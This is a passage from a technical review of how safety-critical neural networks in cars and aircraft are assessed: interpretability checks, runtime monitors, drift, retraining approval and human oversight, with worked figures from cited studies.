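Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures. One of the most prominent, Neural Coverage, adds up how widely the activations in each layer vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that it can fall when testers add tests. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests more. The inventors avoid this by counting a test only if it raises the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the value varied by up to 10.42%. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total, so the measure provides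 little information about the rest of the network.

Many newer driving models use the transformer architecture, which comes from language processing. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six coverage measures on transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, but coverage reflected the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations. An assessor can therefore treat low coverage as a hint that the tests are too similar, but should not accept high coverage as evidence of safety.

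### Heat maps and their sanity tests

A heat map concerns a single decision. The inputs are one image, one output of the network and usually the weights, and the result is a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence. The simplest version uses the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which measures how much the score $S$, for "pedestrian" say, would change if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly.

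A convincing picture may have little to do with the network, however. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several types of heat map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no trained model at all. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar. Adebayo and colleagues therefore devised two tests:

- Weight randomisation replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the heat map should change completely.
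- Label randomisation trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Its heat maps should differ from those of the properly trained network.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight whole regions. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative influences, and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the maps changed in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the answer.

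*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the test's outcome depends on the images used. In a modified test, where each image contained two objects and only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A supplier therefore cannot rely on a published pass for a heat-map method and has to repeat the test on its own model and images.

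When heat maps for object detectors are sanity-checked, the choice of detector may affect the result more than the choice of heat-map method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three detectors, applied four heat-map methods to 15 images and scored the changes by eye on six criteria. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5, while Faster R-CNN scored 1 with two methods and 5 with the other two. They conclude that all four methods pass, but write in captions that Faster R-CNN fails. With so few images and criteria that depend on judgement, an assessor should not read much into the exact scores.

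A heat map that passes its checks gives developers a reason to investigate if it highlights the wrong object. Even when it highlights the right one, the network may be using that object wrongly or relying on something that has no location in the image. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives lighting, weather and the car's own speed as examples. It also reports that one planner's design produced strong highlights in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

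### Concepts and internal features

An assessor can also check whether the activations contain information about a concept that people understand, such as a wet road. The assessor collects images with and without wet roads, runs them through the network and trains a simple classifier on the activations of one layer. If the classifier recognises wet roads in new images, that layer contains the information. These test images must come from different journeys than the training images. Motzkus and Bernhard followed this rule when they tested for the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and deducted points if the activations also revealed which recording a scene came from.

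A network can represent a concept without that concept affecting what the vehicle does. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that a planner that ignores a hazard may have no internal representation of it, or may have one that doesn't affect the planned path. More training images of the hazard might correct the first fault but not necessarily the second.

Concept tests also find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by breaking the activations down without a list of concepts. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations $x$ as

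$$x \approx Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are patterns of activation and $z$ contains the strength of each pattern, with most entries equal to zero. The patterns, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Engineers look at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "car ahead".

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a planner with a single front camera. Groups of features matched the route instruction (straight, left or right) in 98.3% of scenes, but the planner receives the instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive. A more useful experiment combined 9,000 images with three instructions and two histories of the car's movement. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation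 in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds depended only on the instruction and the car's own movement. An assessor could reasonably ask the developer to explain this, though it is not necessarily a fault, since a car turning left should plan differently from one going straight.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited images while keeping the other inputs fixed. In one example, changing a traffic light from green to red strongly shifted a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. To test whether such features control braking, the researchers increased each one separately and reran the planner. The effect on braking had the expected direction in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to an edit and the feature's effect on braking was 0.172,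 so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's name is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does, and an assessor should ask for the results of changing the feature. All these tests were open-loop, meaning that the car's movements did not affect what the camera saw next.

### A traffic-light score that responds to the car ahead

Motzkus and Bernhard document that GTRS, a planner, can give correct results for the wrong reason. GTRS rates many possible paths, with separate scores for collisions, lane keeping, progress and obeying traffic lights. They broke down the activations just before the scoring stage into features and found a group that responds to a vehicle in front.

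They then used circuit analysis, which traces how features affect outputs. For each feature $i$ and score $h$, they calculated

$$I_{h,i} = \text{average of } \bigl|\,f_h(z) - f_h(z^{(i)})\,\bigr|,$$

where $f_h(z)$ is the normal score and $z^{(i)}$ is the same set of features with feature $i$ replaced by its average value. The "car ahead" features affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the recordings. A car close in front often means a junction or a red light, so the network learned to use the car as a sign of the light.

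This shortcut gives the right answer in a queue at a red light. It could fail when the car is first in line, or when the car ahead drives through on red. The analysis does not prove that GTRS would run a red light, because the planner may also use the light itself. It also draws on only the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly. But it gives the assessor a specific failure to test for before release. Developers can remove the leading car from images of red lights, add one to images of green lights, and see whether the traffic-light score changes. They can also calculate a separate failure rate for red lights with no car in front, since an average over all red lights could hide the problem.

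The same analysis can provide reassurance. When Motzkus and Bernhard selected paths that would probably hit the leading car, the "car ahead" features affected the collision scores much more strongly, as they should. Motzkus and Bernhard also report that switching off features linked to errors improved collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance without retraining the network.

In a second planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, so a safety argument that relied on that camera to detect overtaking vehicles would have no basis in what the network learned.

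Developers can sometimes find the shortcuts a network has learned by editing its inputs and checking its outputs, without examining its internals. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports on a planner that had learned to steer around roadworks in a simulator. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own. When the researchers left the obstacle in place but removed the traffic cones, the planner failed to react. The inputs to a real camera network can be edited in far more ways than anyone can try, but internal analysis can suggest which edits to try first.

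The breakdown into features is only an approximation. Motzkus and Bernhard measured this by replacing the activations in GTRS with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With 256 features, the autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variance and GTRS achieved a driving score of 0.497. With 1,024 features, it reproduced slightly less of the variance, 99.2%, but the driving score rose to 0.552. This suggests that a small part of the activations can matter a great deal for driving, so the network may still have a shortcut even if no feature looks suspicious.

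### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent planners include a vision-language model, which processes images and text and can write out its reasoning before it produces a path. The written reasoning may not explain the path, because the path may not depend on it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that planning followed a shortcut based on information supplied as text and bypassed the written reasoning, even when the reasoning was correct. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it remains unclear whether the better results of these models come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language, because the standard driving measures cannot separate the two.

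An assessor should therefore test a model's written reasons like any other output. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, the assessor can remove the pedestrian from the image and check whether both the reason and the path change.

### What EASA asks developers to explain

EASA separates explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for the pilot or controller who uses the system. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need more detail and have more time to study it.

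For the second group, developers should list who needs explanations and what each needs, and document the methods they choose. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. EASA distinguishes methods that explain the model as a whole, such as finding the images that most activate a neuron, from methods that explain one output, such as heat maps. It calls these examples illustrative and sets no pass mark for them. It treats learning assurance as a precondition, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for poor data or weak testing.

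Investigators need recordings from which they can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Because the weights are frozen, they can calculate the activations afterwards by running the recorded inputs through the same model, so the recorder does not have to store them. For this they need the complete inputs, which for a camera means the images themselves, and an exact copy of the model version in use at the time.

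### What an outside assessor needs to see

How much an assessor can check independently depends on access.

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Edited images | Permission to run the model and see its outputs |
| Neuron coverage | Activations for every test image |
| Gradient heat maps | Weights, or software that returns gradients |
| Weight randomisation | Permission to replace the weights |
| Concept tests | Activations for images labelled with the concept |
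| Features and circuits | Activations for a large dataset (415,663 samples in the single-camera study) and permission to change them during a run |
| Label randomisation | Training data, training settings and enough computing power to retrain |

Most of these checks do not require training logs. The logs matter when an assessor finds a shortcut and wants to know which data caused it, or whether the developer had seen it in an earlier version and released the model anyway.

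Developers have reasons to refuse to share their networks and data. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run a copy of the product. Street recordings show faces and number plates, and licences may forbid sharing purchased data. Attackers can also use a network's gradients to calculate changes to an image that people cannot see but that alter the network's output, as Kim and colleagues explain.

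Several compromises would protect the weights while allowing inspection. The assessor could work on the developer's computers and take away only the results. The developer could run the assessor's programs and supply a digital fingerprint of the model file to show that it is the version installed in vehicles. Or the developer could provide an interface that returns activations and gradients without revealing the weights. However, a developer who runs the tests learns what they are and can prepare the next version for them, and an outsider who can make unlimited queries through an interface may be able to build a close copy of the model. For a safety-critical detector, working on the developer's computers seems best because the assessor can follow up unexpected results at once.

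Current approval procedures require much less than this. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) lists the limits of white-box verification among the reasons existing aviation standards do not fit machine learning. For the Collins cruising-altitude network, the FAA accepted an approach that relies on documents and tests against the high-level requirements and does not require anyone to interpret the weights. EASA's explainability objectives require the developer to choose and document the methods, but not to give the authority the weights, training data or logs. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own road vehicles, and federal rules do not require an outside inspection of the driving network before sale.

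## Monitoring the model in service and approving changes to it

Tests, proofs and inspection before release leave some faults in a camera network undiscovered. Developers can limit the damage by adding a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model during operation. In the usual design, the learned model guides the vehicle while its inputs and outputs stay within set limits, and the monitor, which is much simpler than the model, switches to a fallback when they do not. Engineers call this runtime assurance or, in its classic form, a simplex architecture.

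The monitor and the fallback can be conventional software, with written requirements that are traced to the code. If together they keep a wrong output from causing harm, the safety argument depends mainly on them, and an authority can accept weaker evidence about the model. This works only if the monitor detects the failures that matter early enough for the fallback to prevent harm.

### Checking inputs, uncertainty and plausibility

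For the runway detector, an input monitor would check whether distance, light and visibility are within the ODD and look for black or frozen images. It could also compare the network's activations with those from the training images and raise an alarm if they are very different. An unusual object in ordinary weather may still pass these checks, so a monitor should also examine the model's output.

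Valentin, Katz and colleagues built two checks of this kind in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025). Their network finds the four corners of a runway in an image, and a conventional program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. They used a public dataset of 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images, each already cropped around the runway. The version they tested with the monitor had an average error of 0.8 pixels.

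The network also estimates its own uncertainty, as a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. In its standard form, the loss for one coordinate is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma,$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\mu$ the prediction. A small $\sigma$ makes a wrong prediction costly, and a large $\sigma$ adds a cost even when the prediction is right. Training therefore pushes $\sigma$ towards the typical size of the error.

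Such estimates are calibrated if, for example, the true corner lies within the 95% range 95% of the time. Valentin and colleagues found theirs slightly overconfident and suggest widening them by about 20%. But they expect good calibration only on images like the training images. On unfamiliar images, the network may be badly wrong and still output a tiny $\sigma$.

They therefore added a plausibility check, adapted from one that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners. It then calculates where the corners of the real runway, whose dimensions it knows, would appear from there. Finally, it divides each remaining discrepancy by its $\sigma$, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six,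 which leaves two for the check. If the estimates of $\sigma$ are right, the chance that the sum exceeds a threshold $T$ on a good image is

$$e^{-T/2}.$$

A threshold of 13.8 gives a false alarm on one image in 1,000. If the true errors are 20% larger than the network estimates, the sum grows by 44% and false alarms rise to about eight in 1,000.

To test the check, Valentin and colleagues took the network's predictions for the validation images and moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only one artificial fault of one size, and an error of 20 metres would be harder to detect. They report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

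The check also cannot detect an error that looks like a change in the aircraft's position. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, all four corners fit together perfectly and the sum stays low. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, the check weakens as the errors at the four corners become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

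### Storing the right answer for every known error

For a network with few inputs, developers can install a list of its mistakes with the correct outputs. Christensen and colleagues did this for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart HCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right. They ran the networks on every point of a grid of situations and compared the advice with the original table. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the right advice in a much smaller table. In operation, the combined system, called a safety net, checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

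| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems fit into the memory of a current flight management computer. On a workstation processor, they took under 50 microseconds on average to produce an output, while the aircraft needs one update a second. A less accurate network requires a bigger table but does not make the advice worse, because the table corrects all of the network's errors at the grid points.

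In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point, and the guarantee covers only the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart on average, and assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specification for drones would need about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, so their memory figures don't predict what a certified product would need. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images.

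### When to switch, and to what

If a monitor reacted to every alarm, a false-alarm rate of one image in 1,000 would interrupt a system processing 30 images a second about every 33 seconds. Developers can make the monitor wait for several alarms in a row, but an aircraft approaching at 140 knots travels 24 metres during ten images. Waiting also prevents fewer interruptions if false alarms cluster, as misses do.

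The limit has to leave the fallback enough time and distance to work. A car that needs 40 metres to stop cannot wait until an obstacle is 30 metres away to brake. Developers also need a rule for returning control to the model, since a system that switches back and forth near a limit can be more dangerous than one that stays in either mode.

A tractor that loses its view of the field can stop, usually with only a short delay, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can keep flying it. A conventional autopilot could climb away from the runway using satellite and inertial navigation, which do not depend on the camera, but the aircraft would still have to land somewhere. Many present systems instead rely on a pilot or driver, who also has limits as a fallback.

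Cars are in between, because stopping in a motorway lane can cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. China's new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, covers systems that ask a person to take over. If the person doesn't respond, the system must perform a manoeuvre to reduce the risk and be able to change lanes while doing so, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulations and drafts. To change lanes safely, the car has to detect what is in the next lane. If the camera network caused the alarm, the fallback needs radar or another independent source to do this.

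### Missed failures and false alarms

A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also interrupts more journeys on which nothing was wrong. Let $F$ be the number of dangerous model failures, $m$ the share that the monitor misses, $A$ the number of false alarms and $r$ the chance that using the fallback ends in an accident. If every missed failure causes an accident, the expected number of accidents is

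$$Fm + \bigl(F(1-m) + A\bigr)\,r.$$

The table compares three settings of a hypothetical monitor over 100,000 landings, 100 of which have a dangerous failure. The settings catch 99%, 95% and 80% of the failures and give false alarms on 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the other landings, respectively.

| Setting | Failures missed | False alarms | Accidents if $r$ is 1 in 10,000 | Accidents if $r$ is 1 in 100 |
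|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 4,995 | 1.5 | 52 |
| Medium | 5 | 999 | 5.1 | 16 |
| Tolerant | 20 | 100 | 20 | 22 |

The monitor's sensitive setting is best when the fallback is nearly harmless, even though 98% of the alarms are false. When the fallback is risky, that setting causes more than three times as many accidents as the medium one. A developer therefore needs to measure how safe the fallback is before choosing the threshold, and a monitor that suits a tractor may make an aircraft less safe.

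### Monitors that fail with the model

Suppose a model fails on one landing in 1,000 and its monitor is expected to miss one failure in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in 100,000 landings. If the monitor actually misses half of the failures, there will be one in 2,000 landings, or 50 times as many.

A monitor can easily miss a model's errors when developers train both on the same data. If no training image shows snow on a runway, the detector may mistake the edge of the cleared strip for the edge of the runway. A second network trained on the same images to recognise difficult cases has no examples of snow causing an error either. Shared labels create the same problem, because a monitor trained on wrong labels will approve the errors the model learned from them.

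Monitors are more independent if they use a different sensor, a map or a law of physics. The geometric check of Valentin and colleagues compares the corners with the runway's known dimensions, which did not come from the training images. It is only partly independent, though, because it weights the discrepancies by the network's own estimates of $\sigma$. If the network outputs a very large $\sigma$, a large error passes the check, so a large $\sigma$ should itself trigger an alarm.

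Developers have to measure a monitor's miss rate on the model's real failures, which are scarce. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures requires it to catch all of 300 independent failures. At one failure per 1,000 landings, that means 300,000 landings. Developers can create artificial failures much faster, but the result applies only to the kinds of failure they thought of.

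### Drift after approval

A frozen model can become less safe in service through data drift or concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because a lens ages or an airline starts flying to a hazier airport. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when an authority gives a road marking a new meaning. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring as continuously comparing inputs and outputs in service with a baseline from training. It also finds that practical guidance for the in-service phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

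Data drift is the easier of the two to detect because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose the ODD for the runway detector assumes haze on 1% of approaches. If 20 of the next 1,000 approaches have haze instead of the expected 10, chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 300 times. Counting failures would be much slower, because even with haze on 10% of approaches, the detector in the earlier example fails on only 11 in 10,000, or about one in 1,000.

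To find concept drift, developers need to know the correct outputs for inputs the model received in service. After a landing, the aircraft's recorded track shows where the runway was, so a program can check the runway detector's earlier outputs. When a car brakes for no obvious reason, someone usually has to watch the video.

Because accidents are rare, developers also track near misses and other early signs of trouble. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises an analysis of such indicators that the European Commission presented to the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026. The analysis used data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision does so about 83% of the time. Both are useful warning signs,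 but the recordings show human drivers. An automated car may keep different distances, so its developers would have to establish new thresholds.

### What manufacturers must report

The UN's new rules for automated driving rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the automated driving system's whole life. They must also continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. Regulation No. 185, the version for countries with type approval, is still in an objection period that the United Nations (2026) opened on 30 July.

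Manufacturers have to report individual serious events and also send periodic reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, objected to the reporting thresholds in the January draft. It argued that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing after a minor impact that damaged only a sensor. The Alliance represents the companies that would have to file the reports, but its point about towing is fair if the purpose is to count severe accidents. A low threshold is more useful for detecting drift, because minor collisions are more frequent and reveal a change sooner.

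Regulators themselves see gaps. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for classes of events and an explicit link from reported findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also asked for recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet. Cars with the same model share its faults, so a fault in one may require the manufacturer to stop thousands at once. Japan pointed out that with end-to-end systems, in which one model does the whole driving task, investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident and so cannot easily tell whether a correction has removed it.

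*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, also requires manufacturers to send in-use data to approval authorities. In the United States, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

### Why the weights stay frozen

A vehicle could in principle correct its own model's weights as it drives. Developers of safety equipment generally rule this out so that the model in service remains the one that was tested, and EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval. If vehicles did update their own weights, each would learn from its own journeys, and a fleet of 10,000 would soon have 10,000 different models. Nobody would have checked the new data or its labels, and an accident investigator would need a copy of the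 weights from the moment of the crash.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train before release, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* reports that the FAA's roadmap applies additional oversight to learning AI through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation. A strict monitor could limit what a learning model does, but developers would still need new evidence after every change to the model. With a data flywheel, the weights change only when the developers release a new frozen version.

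### When retraining needs fresh approval

In conventional software, a correction usually changes a few lines. Engineers trace which functions use those lines, repeat the affected tests and keep the rest of the evidence. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, even if the developers added only a few hundred images of cyclists, so they cannot identify a part of the network that is unaffected.

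A better average can also hide new failures. Suppose an old detector misses 1,000 of 10,000 signs and a new one misses 800. The new one may have corrected 500 of the old misses and introduced 300 of its own. If those 300 include most of the stop signs, the update has made the car more dangerous. Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of the cases that only the new version gets wrong.

Aviation rules in the United States and Europe classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A developer would struggle to claim this for a retrained safety-related model before repeating the tests, so retraining should count as a major change unless the authority has agreed otherwise in advance.

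UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates to road vehicles, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing updates. Before each release, they must determine and record whether the update affects any approved system. They can release it to customers if it doesn't; otherwise it goes to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or demand new tests. Identification numbers link the approved software to the regulations it has to meet. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, has separate chapters on software identification and on changes to the vehicle type.

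This procedure depends on the manufacturer's own first assessment, which is harder for a neural network than for a changed line of code. The UN group has not settled the matter for automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics the group left for later. The Alliance also complains that the draft is unclear about how manufacturers should handle changes to the ODD after certification. In the United States, no federal authority has to approve an update beforehand.

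### A fixed model and a monthly update

The table compares a model that stays unchanged with one that its developers retrain every month for the same task and hardware.

| Evidence | Fixed model | Model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements and ODD | Keep, and check for drift | Keep, unless the update extends the ODD |
| Data review | Keep | Review new images and labels, and check for overlap with the test set |
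| Test results | Keep while conditions match | Repeat all tests, with new test images at intervals |
| Formal proofs | Keep | Rerun for the new weights |
| Inspection of features and shortcuts | Keep | Repeat, since features may have changed |
| Corrections in a safety net | Keep | Rebuild, since the errors will be different |
| Monitor thresholds and miss rate | Recheck if inputs drift | Measure again on the new model's failures |
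| Code of a conventional monitor and fallback | Keep | Keep if unchanged |
| Check of the installed version | Keep | Repeat after each conversion |

Computers can do some of this work with little help. Christensen and colleagues needed about 77 hours to train their final HCAS networks and 269 hours for VCAS, so a monthly update cycle is feasible for systems of that size. People must still review labels and investigate new failures, which doesn't get much faster with practice if every update brings unfamiliar data.

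Experience on the road is the hardest evidence to replace when a model changes. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night collects about 72,000 hours in a month. If none of them fails, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. If the model stays the same for a year without a failure, they can claim a limit more than ten times lower. If they update it monthly, the count restarts with each update, and the fleet never reaches the 300,000 hours needed to show a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour. Developers can reuse earlier hours only if they can show that the new version is at least as safe in the situations those hours covered.

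A serious disadvantage of a fixed model is that it keeps every fault found in service. Developers can reduce the conflict between correcting faults and keeping the model fixed by grouping corrections into fewer releases. They can also run each candidate in the vehicles for some weeks without giving it control, and compare its outputs with those of the approved model on the same images. This exposes many new failures safely, but it doesn't show how traffic would have reacted to the candidate's driving. If a known fault is too dangerous to leave until the next release, the manufacturer can narrow the ODD at once, for example by disabling the system in haze, without changing the approved weights.

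## Human oversight and its measured limits

Many safety arguments rely on people to handle errors made by the model and its monitor. Before release, experts review the evidence and decide whether the system may enter service. They have weeks to do this and can ask for more tests. Once the system is in service, drivers, pilots, controllers and remote staff supervise it, and they may have only two seconds to intervene when it fails.

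### Expert review before release

Conventional standards already require independent checks. DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, and developers must meet 30 of them "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. Level D has 26 objectives, two of which require independence. For the main safety reviews at ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires a reviewer from outside the responsible department, with separate management, resources and authority over release.

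Independent review matters at least as much for a learned model, because the people who chose the training images will find it hard to notice what they left out. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) calls for independent auditing of the data, algorithms and design process.

Reviewers have most influence at gates, points that a project may not pass without their approval. The FAA traditionally reviews airborne software at four stages: planning, development, verification and final approval. For a learned model, sensible gates would come before developers collect data, before they train, before the final test and before release. The gate before the final test is easy to neglect, but if reviewers first see the test set after developers have used it, they can correct its faults only by asking for a new one.

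Stroeve and colleagues propose repeating a seven-step assessment each time a design becomes more mature. Assessors work through critical scenarios and rate ten areas, including safety, human factors and liability, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. The designers then revise the system or move to the next stage. The researchers illustrated the method with an assistant that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. It is still in development, so the findings are qualitative.

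Experts can realistically judge whether a requirement makes sense, whether the ODD omits a condition they know from experience, whether the reasons for excluding data are sound, and whether a counterexample matters, but they cannot verify a low failure rate by looking at outputs. At five seconds a frame, a reviewer would need 50 hours to check one hour of video recorded at ten frames a second.

Reviewers can also watch the future supervisors at work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *OSO 20* sets out human-factors requirements for drone operations. At the highest level of robustness, the applicant must show that the remote crew's workload stays acceptable in emergencies, assess how well the emergency procedures work and what delays to expect, and check that the most urgent alarms come first. The authority may ask to witness the evaluation of the controls and displays. Watching a crew is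 a better use of experts than asking them to approve a neural network they cannot interpret, because they can see whether the crew copes.

### EASA's levels, from 1A to 3B

How much a supervisor has to do depends on how much the system decides. EASA classifies systems into three main levels, each with two sublevels.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The system gathers or analyses information | A display outlines small boats in a ship's camera image |
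| 1B, human assistance | The system suggests a decision and the person chooses | A tool proposes a landing order to a controller |
| 2A, cooperation | The system acts under the person's direction | An aircraft taxis along a route that its pilot has approved |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and system share tasks and can reassign them, under the person's supervision | A virtual co-pilot takes over navigation while the pilot deals with an engine fault |
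| 3A, advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and a person can intervene when alerted | A cargo ship steers itself and calls a remote operator in heavy traffic |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A drone that has lost its radio link chooses where to land |

EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to a decision. Its proposed new concept paper also explores Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or where EASA expects no user to be present.

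Aviation has little operational experience with the middle of this scale. According to Stroeve and colleagues, AI for the cockpit and the air traffic control room is still in research and development. One of the systems shown at an EASA conference in September 2026 helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker insists that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). That fits the formal description of Level 1B. But if pilots accept the advice 999 times out of 1,000 because it is nearly always right, they may stop checking it, and the system would then be making the decisions in practice.

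### What a supervisor needs

The clearest list of what oversight requires comes from shipping. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. It has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, crew members and remote operators who manage such a ship should be able to:

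- understand and interpret the system's outputs;
- supervise the system and verify its decisions, as appropriate;
- intervene or override it if required.

The code also calls for operators to have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. Remote operators need at least the qualifications required by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene, who may work ashore if nobody is on board. This requirement makes the code stricter than EASA's scale, because it does not allow a ship to operate permanently at Level 3B.

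Some of these provisions are hard to meet. Operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function without risk to the task, yet the code doesn't define "ample time" in seconds or set a test of preparedness. A flag state could make this measurable by asking the owner to show, in trials with ordinary crews, how long the crews take to understand a developing collision and act. Under the code, remote operators should already take part in validating the system in realistic conditions before certification, and that validation could include such trials.

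The information shown to the user has to suit the time available. EASA treats operational explainability, meaning explanations for the person using the system, as a human factors matter. Someone reading four words a second needs five seconds for a 20-word explanation, and an aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers 360 metres in that time. For the runway detector, drawing the detected corners over the camera image would be better. A pilot can see at a glance if the corners are on the wrong strip of tarmac, whereas a confidence score of 98% would only encourage the pilot to accept the error.

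Stroeve and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the less able people are to judge whether it is trustworthy. She also argues that more intelligent systems are more obscure, which makes their limits harder to work out.

### Five supervisors compared

| Supervisor | Supervises | Usual time to act | Means of control |
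|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a partly automated car | One car, continuously | Seconds | Steering wheel and brakes |
| Remote assistant for driverless cars | Many cars, when they ask | The car often waits | Advice; at some companies, slow remote driving |
| Air traffic controller with a sequencing tool | Several aircraft | Minutes | Rejecting the advice and instructing pilots |
| Supervisor of a driverless metro | Many trains | Seconds if someone is on the track, minutes for most faults | Ordering a stop, cutting the power or sending staff |
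| Remote ship crew | One or more ships | Minutes at sea, less in harbour | Steering and engines, if the link works |

The driver has the most direct controls but the least time to use them. The air traffic controller is much better placed, with minutes to think and a reason to stay involved, because each instruction to a pilot still goes through them. A metro supervisor can stop a train, usually without creating a new danger, but cannot shorten its braking distance.

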